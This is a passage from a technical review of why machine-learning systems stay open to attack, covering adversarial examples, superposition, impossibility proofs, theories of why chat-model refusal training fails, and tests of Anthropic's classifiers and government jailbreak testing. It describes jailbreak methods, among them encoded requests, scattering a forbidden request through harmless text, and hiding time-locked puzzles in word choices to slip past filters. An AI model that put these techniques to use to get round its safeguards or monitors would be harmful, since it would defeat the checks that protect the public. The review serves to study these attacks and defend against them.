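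So a new architecture trained for accuracy on the same data should also be vulnerable, and adversarial examples made for other networks should fool it to the extent that it uses the same patterns as those networks. Vision transformers fit this prediction fairly well. Attacks often fail to transfer between them and convolutional networks, but both are vulnerable to direct attacks.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses the objection that the new network may have copied the old one, since the old one's errors determined the labels. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's parameters. It could only be copying the features, as they claim it does.

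In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier. They don't transfer to other classifiers, and a new network trained on them doesn't learn to recognize ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that brittle features are enough to cause the weakness. Image networks alone therefore have at least two kinds of adversarial example.

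In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the brittle patterns are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They made CIFAR-10 images that contained mainly the brittle patterns of a network trained with labels. They trained new networks on these images in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. The worst of the four methods reached 31% of the accuracy it got when trained on ordinary photographs. With images that contained mainly robust features, the worst method reached 79%.

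Adversarial examples followed the same division. They transferred well between three convolutional architectures trained with labels, but poorly between two copies of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Li and colleagues call the brittle patterns shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This qualifies Ilyas and colleagues' claim without overturning it, because a pattern can be a shortcut and still predict labels on new photographs. The result also suggests that new architectures keep the old weakness partly because researchers usually changed the network but kept the task.

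Another of Ilyas and colleagues' results held up less well in the retest. They had reported that ordinary training on images stripped of brittle features produces a fairly robust network. Using a stronger attack and changes of up to 4 brightness levels, Li and colleagues measured only 12.4% robust accuracy in one such test, and close to zero with some of the other training methods. Removing brittle patterns from the data evidently doesn't remove most of the weakness.

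### Storing more features than there is room for

Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in the data, but not how a network stores them. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with two numbers can hold only two directions at right angles. If it stores three features, some of their directions must overlap, and features with overlapping directions affect each other's readings. Researchers call this overlapping storage "superposition" and the unwanted effects "interference".

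Suppose a layer with two numbers stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\quad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$, the layer holds $a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying this sum by the feature's own direction. Any two of these directions have a product of −0.5, so the reading for the first feature is

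$$a_1-0.5\,a_2-0.5\,a_3.$$

When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, it gets all three right. This kind of storage works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

An attacker who can change each strength by up to 0.3 weakens the first feature to 0.7 and raises the other two to 0.3. The first reading falls to 0.7 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.4, and the network misses a feature that is still more than twice as strong as either of the others. If the layer had three numbers and stored the features at right angles, the reading would be 0.7, and the attack would fail. In a large layer, hundreds of unrelated features might each interfere slightly, and an attacker can make all their effects push the reading in the same direction. Training for the average case allows this because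 ordinary inputs rarely activate so many interfering features at once.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers and then recover them. When each feature appeared less often, the networks stored more features and became easier to attack. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training reduced the overlap between features. In these toy networks, superposition and robustness each affected the other.

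For ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the second direction, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They measured superposition by training a second network to rebuild each layer's activity from a few features at a time, on the assumption that more overlap between features makes this harder. Rebuilding was more accurate for the more robust networks. Multi-step attacks also raised the number of active features in the last block of layers from about 126 to 351, though a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The results fit the theory, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and some other change might also make its activity easier to rebuild.

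Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made a more exact prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built small networks with a layer that has fewer numbers than there are classes, so the evidence for different classes overlaps. They calculated the best attack from these overlaps in advance, and projected gradient descent found almost the same one. The two attacks had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and a random direction scores about 0. When the layer had one number per class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

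Their experiments with small networks also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer. When the features in the data occurred independently, each training run arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on another network. That figure rose to 98% when the data largely determined which features occurred together and different runs produced almost the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When that layer held only two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Linear spam filters are a simpler example of vulnerability without superposition, since they have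 no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

The theory predicts that any architecture that stores more features than it has dimensions will be open to attack. That probably includes every large language model. For instance, Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using lists of 4,096 numbers. But none of these experiments tested whether interference causes jailbreaks.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with brittle features. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, treating the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70, leaving fewer features to overlap. In two of the four settings, ordinary training dropped none. However, the experiment's design made this result likely from the start. The weak features were 30 times weaker than the strong ones, so a small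 attack could swamp them, and Elimadi tested only settings in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

### Does robustness need more data?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that even for simple data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. The gap holds for every training method and kind of model, so no new architecture could close it.

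A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from dogs using 10,000 inputs per example. Each input averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. We set each weight to the average of its input over the training examples, after reversing the signs for dogs. With 10 training examples, the weights are mostly noise, but their effects on a new example largely cancel out, and the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by 0.05 can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up instead, which cuts accuracy to about 16%. With 100 training examples, the weights are accurate enough that the classifier is still right 99.8% of the time under the same attack.

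Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets, and they suggest it at least partly explains why robust training is hard. The record on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, since Bartoldson and colleagues needed 300 million artificial images to reach 73.71%. But more data doesn't seem to help much unless the training goal also changes. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests, even networks pre-trained in the ordinary way on 300 million images lost accuracy under attack.

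### Why refusal training fails

Most of these theories concern small changes to an input that has one correct label. Jailbreaks needn't be small, and the model often interprets the request correctly. The best-known explanations of jailbreaks therefore start with how developers train chatbots.

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, describes two ways in which training a model to refuse harmful requests can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers also train the model to predict text and follow instructions, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with that training. The second is mismatched generalization. The model learns to read many languages and formats from its general training text, but its refusal training covers far fewer, so it may understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

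They designed new attacks around these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. For every request in a collection from the developers' safety tests, at least one attack worked, and the new attacks did better than jailbreaks people had found by trial and error. This is good evidence that the ideas help find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they explain those weaknesses, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterward as a case that refusal training didn't cover.

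Mismatched generalization predicts that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak in some ways. Wei and colleagues found that requests in an unusual encoding could jailbreak GPT-4 but not the weaker GPT-3.5, which couldn't read the encoding well enough. A new architecture wouldn't remove this weakness unless refusal training covered everything the model could understand.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, offers a more specific mechanism. They compared chat models with versions of the same models without refusal training. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful answers, but much more similar probabilities to later tokens. Even models without refusal training mostly refused if the answer began with a refusal. Trained models would often continue a harmful answer once it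 had begun.

This is what average-case training should produce. In the example conversations, refusals nearly always start with the first word, so training can lower the loss by changing only the opening of the model's answers. The model is almost never trained on an answer that starts to comply with a harmful request and then stops. The theory also fits the success of Zou and colleagues' search, which aims only for a compliant opening.

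Qi and colleagues tested a remedy by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The model resisted several kinds of attack much better, but gradient-guided search still sometimes succeeded. Later results also suggest that shallow training is only part of the problem. The Circuit Breakers defense doesn't rely on a refusal in the opening words, yet Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack broke it.

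*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared cause for jailbreaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In two small open models, they report that a remedy for either problem can reduce the other. Their theory is less convincing because one of its two main results assumes that a constant in the hallucination loss is close to zero, while the other assumes that the same constant is large. Each remedy might reduce both problems simply by making the model more cautious.

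### One cause or several?

The table gives a judgment of how well each explanation covers the three kinds of system.

| Explanation | Linear spam filters | Image networks | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the average case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many small effects adding up in a linear score | Partly; a few large weights mattered more | Partly; the strict version is false | Mainly for attacks through pictures |
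| Predictive but brittle features | Yes; innocent words are an example | Yes, with the best evidence | Plausible, but largely untested |
| Superposition | No | Shown in small or narrowed networks | Possible, but untested for jailbreaks |
| Too little data for robustness | Possible | Partly | Untested |
| Competing objectives and mismatched generalization | No | No | Yes, though the categories are broad |
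| Shallow refusal training | No | No | Partly |

Average-case training is the only explanation that covers every column, but it is also the least specific. It explains why ordinary training doesn't remove the weakness, but the failures seem to have several causes. A spammer adds words that really are more common in legitimate mail. An altered photograph can exploit a faint texture, a quirk of one network or overlapping features. A jailbreak can succeed because refusal training never covered a certain way of asking.

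Some remedies for one of these weaknesses don't help with the others, which suggests that the weaknesses don't all have one specific cause. Training a chat model to refuse partway through an answer can't help an image classifier, which has no requests to refuse. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments with chat models that accept pictures, refusal training blocked most of the text attacks but none of the attacks through altered pictures.

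The evidence therefore favors several causes, which persist because developers keep training for average success. A new architecture might well resist attacks made for older ones, as vision transformers often did, but if developers train it in the usual way, it will probably still fail against attacks designed for it.

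## Do mathematical proofs show that the weakness cannot be removed?

A different way of training can remove the weakness only if a robust model exists and training can find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: a robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take an infeasible amount of computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Proofs address the first three, but each relies on assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker that may not hold for real systems.

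### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

The best-known theorems rely on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a region holds even a small share of the points, nearly all points lie close to it.

Suppose each point has 150,528 coordinates, as a colour photograph might, and each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical point then lies about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388$\sigma$, from the centre, but the standard deviation along any single direction is only $\sigma$. Now suppose a classifier misclassifies the 1% of points that lie beyond a flat boundary. The boundary must be 2.33$\sigma$ from the centre, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Half of all points can therefore reach an error by moving at most 2.33$\sigma$, which is 0.6% of their typical distance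 from the centre.

A differently shaped error region can't do better. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the error rate is $\mu$, and $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance to the nearest error is at most

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. In three dimensions a typical point is only about 1.7$\sigma$ from the centre, so 2.33$\sigma$ is a large move, while in 150,528 dimensions it is tiny.

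Making fewer errors helps, but slowly. The limit rises from 4.75$\sigma$ with one error in a million to 6.0$\sigma$ with one in a billion.

Ford and colleagues added bell-curve noise to photographs, so the theorem applies exactly to the noisy copies, even though real photographs don't follow a bell curve. If a classifier misreads 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, at least half the copies lie within 2.33$\sigma$ of an error. The five networks they tested were close to this limit. Adversarial training moved the errors farther away mainly by making the network more accurate in noise. No such theorem exists for clean photographs, but the distances they measured from those photographs to errors were close to those for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise.

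### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task simple enough to analyze completely, in which a network decides whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. The trained network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

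They proved that if any model correctly classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere, with $p$ at least one half but below 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Three networks of very different sizes and designs came close to this limit.

But the theorem doesn't apply to a model that makes no errors, and such a model exists for this task. A simpler network, whose form suited spheres, learned the task perfectly when it had an unlimited supply of new examples. When it was trained on only a million, its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, but it still had adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss fell but errors appeared, so at least on this task, training for average performance led the network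 away from a robust solution.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates. A region that holds 1% of such a space lies close to at least half of it, and any region that holds half lies close to nearly all of it. As a result, when an input is made of $n$ independent parts, an attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them, or roughly 100 out of 10,000. The words of a real email aren't independent, so the result doesn't transfer directly to text.

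### A theorem that covers even perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did not assume that the classifier makes any errors. They considered images whose $n$ numbers lie between 0 and 1, and a class whose images are at most $U$ times as dense anywhere as they would be if spread evenly over all possible images. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of all possible images, take a random image from the class. With probability at least

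$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

the classifier either gets it wrong already or changes its answer after some change with an L2 size of at most $\epsilon$.

Setting $\epsilon$ to 10 allows all 150,528 numbers in a photograph to change by about 6.6 brightness levels each. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ is 1, and the chance that an image is safe is below $10^{-274}$. But such a class consists of random static. If each number instead stays within one half of its range, $U$ is at least $2^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{45{,}313}$. The formula then gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\epsilon$ is at least about 129, a third of the largest possible distance between two images. Photographs are probably far more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

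The theorem also guarantees almost nothing for small L-infinity limits, which are the usual ones in tests. It counts every change of label as a success for the attacker, even if the altered picture really shows a different object. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes such theorems from those that count only wrong answers. The second kind applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

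Shafahi and colleagues found that robustness doesn't depend on the number of pixels alone. Like Tanay and Griffin, they enlarged pictures of digits, and proved that the limit on robustness grows in step with the enlargement. Photographs from CIFAR-10 were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixels, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways. They concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

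### Are photographs concentrated enough?

Researchers can partly test the main assumption. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for regions that hold a given share of a real dataset but have few other images nearby. If a classifier made all its errors in such a region, an attacker could push only a few other images into it. In most settings they tried, the regions they found left room for classifiers much more robust than the best existing ones.

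Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using regions with a single flat boundary. They found that concentration would allow a robust accuracy above 93% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, compared with about 82% by the earlier method. The best classifier on RobustBench's list reaches 73.71%. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a region containing 1% of the digits at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the rest, while an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

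Nobody has built a classifier that makes its errors only in such a region, and doing so may be infeasible. But these measurements are strong evidence that concentration isn't the main reason image networks fail. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, a large share of the data's probability must lie in a small volume, which is plausibly true of photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

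### How large must a robust network be?

A network may be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a function's output can change per unit of distance moved by the input. With $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

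$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. A model with 1,000 parameters can fit them, but its $L$ must be around 10, so for some inputs a change of 0.1 can change the output by 1. Reducing $L$ to around 1 takes 100,000 parameters.

The proof again relies on concentration. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all points, so it is very unlikely to match labels that are partly random. For one fixed function, the chance of fitting all $n$ examples is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges into the formula above.

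The theorem assumes that the data are concentrated in this sense, or are a mixture of groups that are each concentrated. It also assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the model fits the training examples more closely than the underlying pattern would allow. A developer can avoid fitting them that closely by stopping training early. $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may occur far from any ordinary image. A function can fit the data and still have a very small average slope.

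Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this estimate highly speculative. It uses a dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels, because a photograph has far more pixels than independent ways of varying. For handwritten digits, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy was already high at somewhere between 0.2 and 3 million parameters, so the estimate was roughly right but somewhat too high.

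Later work relaxes the assumptions, but sometimes proves a weaker limit. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any data within a bounded space, but its limit is only $\sqrt{n/p}$. In the example above, this is about 1 for the model with 1,000 parameters, which is hardly a restriction. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (November 2026) extends the law to other cases, including models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another.

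None of this shows that robustness is impossible. Bubeck and Sellke also describe a smooth function that fits the data with about $nd$ parameters, so a large enough model can meet the requirement.

### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient, training may not find it in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which this is true. A simple linear classifier quickly learns to be accurate on it. With unlimited computation, a moderate number of examples is enough to find a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in a very broad class can find one.

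These algorithms learn only from averages over the data, such as how often a pattern occurs with a label. Gradient descent is one of them, because the gradient of the loss is an average over examples. In the constructed task, the information needed for robustness lies in a few randomly chosen directions, where the data have nearly the same averages as plain noise. The number of queries needed by an algorithm that uses only averages therefore grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the answers are extremely precise.

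This proves that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning, but only for a task designed to make it harder. Nobody has shown that the robust patterns in photographs are hard to find in the same way. Adversarial training produces partly robust image classifiers, which suggests that robust learning is easier on photographs than on the constructed task.

Bubeck and colleagues also argue that a shortage of data is not the main cause. They proved that, under common assumptions about the data, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. Even in Schmidt and colleagues' central example, the number needed for robustness grows only with the square root of the dimension, so 10,000 dimensions require on the order of 100 examples instead of one.

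### Can a prompt bring out any behavior that remains?

Theorems about small changes don't carry over directly to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks lack fixed limits and formal definitions, as Rando and colleagues note, so theorists have to supply their own.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assume that every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for a given behavior, such as politeness. They describe the language model's output as a mixture,

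$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_-$ behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Refusal training makes $\alpha$ small. They proved that if $\alpha$ is above zero and the two parts stay different enough, some prompt makes the model behave almost entirely like $\mathbb{P}_-$.

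This is because a prompt changes the weights. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each twice as probable under the bad part as under the good part, so that each sentence doubles the odds in favour of the bad part. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1. If $\alpha$ were a million times smaller, the attacker would need only 20 more sentences. A protective instruction at the start of the conversation also shifts the odds by only a finite amount, which a longer prompt can overcome.

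Wolf and colleagues found signs of this process in LLaMA models, whose behavior moved toward that of a badly behaved version as the prompt grew. The doubtful assumption is that the good part keeps assigning the attacker's sentences lower probability than the bad part does, however many there are. This might not hold for a model that has learned to expect hostile messages from users and refuse anyway. Each new hostile sentence would then be weaker evidence of which part is producing the text, and the odds could stop rising. The theorem also allows prompts of any length, while a developer can limit length and watch for suspicious conversations.

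### Filters weaker than the model

A developer can also put a separate filter in front of the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can detect every harmful prompt without blocking harmless ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds to solve, and the model has ten seconds to run but the filter has only one. The attacker puts a harmful request inside the puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of a harmless-looking message. Ordinary text involves many arbitrary word choices, so the filter can't distinguish the attacker's from innocent ones. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the request.

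The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. It also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, a setup that Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. Two other versions of the result defeat much more powerful filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

A similar proof covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. It requires a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognize. If harm is easy to recognize in the answer, as it may be when the answer gives plain instructions, a filter can block it.

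Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorem supports this conclusion for an arbitrary, untrusted model but not for a particular commercial one, because it shows that some models defeat all fast filters, not that every model does. A developer can also let the filter use the model's internal activity, which the proof excludes. Still, a milder form of the problem occurs in practice. For example, a filter no more capable than GPT-3.5 would presumably have missed the encoded requests that jailbroke GPT-4.

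*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on another kind of defense, a program that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. The theorem applies to programs that leave harmless prompts usable and are continuous, which means that a slight change in the prompt can't make the output jump suddenly. It doesn't cover filters that either pass or block a prompt, because their output does jump, and it doesn't cover refusal training or human review. The paper warns against concluding that defense is futile.

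### Are people a counterexample?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn cite human vision as evidence against the first possibility, that no robust classifier exists. People seem to recognize objects robustly, with a low error rate. If they do, photographs can't be as concentrated as the impossibility theorems require.

People aren't perfectly robust, however. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that changes designed to fool a group of convolutional networks also made people choose the wrong label more often. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked people questions such as which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. This slight preference is much less serious than mistaking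 a bus for an ostrich.

Chong Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that small, targeted changes to a picture could disturb individual neurons in monkeys' visual systems about as much as they disturb units in adversarially trained networks. A monkey may still recognize the object, since it can combine the responses of many neurons.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, so the attacks on people were made for networks and then transferred. Networks, too, look much more robust to transferred attacks than to white-box attacks. Human vision is therefore good evidence that classifiers far better than today's can exist, but weak evidence that a perfectly robust one can. It also doesn't show whether training can find such a classifier efficiently, because human vision came from evolution as well as learning.

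### A nearby error can still be hard to find

Most of these theorems show either that a harmful input exists, which an attacker would still have to find, or that a robust model must be large or hard to learn.

| Result | Where it rules out perfect robustness | What it implies about the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inequality (Ford and colleagues) | Noisy inputs, if the classifier gets some of them wrong | Nothing; it shows only that an error is near |
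| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes spread widely enough over all possible images | Nothing |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Nowhere; it sets a minimum size for smooth fitting | Nothing |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One constructed task, for efficient learning from averages | Nothing |
| Wolf and colleagues | Models with a distinct badly behaved part that keeps some weight | Longer prompts as that weight falls |
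| Ball and colleagues | Fast filters in front of a constructed model | Low, but only against that model |

Wolf and colleagues come closest to showing that attacks must stay easy, because their proof includes a way to build the prompt, and the prompt's length grows slowly as training improves. But their result depends on the two parts of the mixture staying different. Even if a short prompt would work, an attacker may need many attempts to find suitable sentences, and the developer may close the account first.

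An input can exist and still be too hard to find. A digital lock that opens for only one of $2^{128}$ possible keys isn't perfectly secure, since the right key exists, but someone trying a trillion keys a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. Shafahi and colleagues mention this kind of computational hardness as one way to get around their theorems in practice.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a learning problem and a classifier for which small adversarial changes exist, but an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find them than one with unlimited power. This example, too, is artificial. A defense that made attacks computationally hard, unlike the image defenses that hid the gradient, would have to resist every efficient search method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

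## How well do the safeguards on leading models resist attack in 2026?

No theorem shows that harmful prompts must be easy to find, and the companies behind the leading models mostly try to make them hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accepts that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and says the company wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to discover them. Safeguards are therefore best judged by how much work a jailbreak takes and how much the model helps the attacker afterward.

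### Filters trained from a written list of rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented safeguard around a commercial model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate language models that monitor the chatbot. One checks the user's message, and the other estimates after every token of the chatbot's answer how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

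The "constitution" is a list, in plain English, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. Anthropic used the list to have a language model without refusal training write requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaking techniques, and a model generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also added many harmless requests so that the classifiers wouldn't block too many of them. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data.

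To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000, and their task was to find one strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, but no strategy in them got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

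The contest required one strategy for all ten questions because an untrained person would need correct answers at many steps to build such a weapon. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and a partial answer may be enough for some of them, so this calculation only illustrates the reasoning.

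The early version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a milder version with smaller classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The attempts included techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, but they were a fixed collection. Unlike the early version, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, the milder version hadn't yet faced people who could adapt to it.

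### A much cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two gaps in the original design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material, or have the chatbot answer in a code that a filter can't interpret without seeing the question. Anthropic's new classifier therefore reads the question and answer together, which initially increased the computation needed for classification by half.

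The company then reduced the computation needed by keeping most exchanges away from that classifier. In the final system, a linear probe checks every exchange first. The probe takes the numbers that the chatbot has already computed in each of its layers, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up. The spam filters of 2004 did the same calculation, but on single words instead of features learned by a language model. The probe adds almost no computation, because the chatbot computes those numbers anyway. Of every 100,000 ordinary exchanges, the probe passes about 5,500 to the more computationally demanding classifier, and the system blocks about 50.

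Anthropic again paid people to attack each version. The table shows how many jailbreaks got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
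| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but the system in the first row of the table had already achieved most of that drop.

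Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. However, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that one automated attack got 92% to 100% of its attempts past the company's latest deployed biology classifier. The test used only 25 harmful prompts and counted any exchange the classifier didn't block as a success, whether or not the answer was useful. Even so, the paid program's result now looks like much weaker evidence about the best attackers than about the people who joined it.

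### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation, and has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which gives the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The later model took about 40 times as long.

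The expert broke the first model with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the second. That is progress, since most people who might misuse a model can't invent new attacks. But the figure comes from one pair of models and one of the best-defended subjects. Davies reports that getting a model to help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes, and that models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The owner of a downloaded model can switch off any filters around it.

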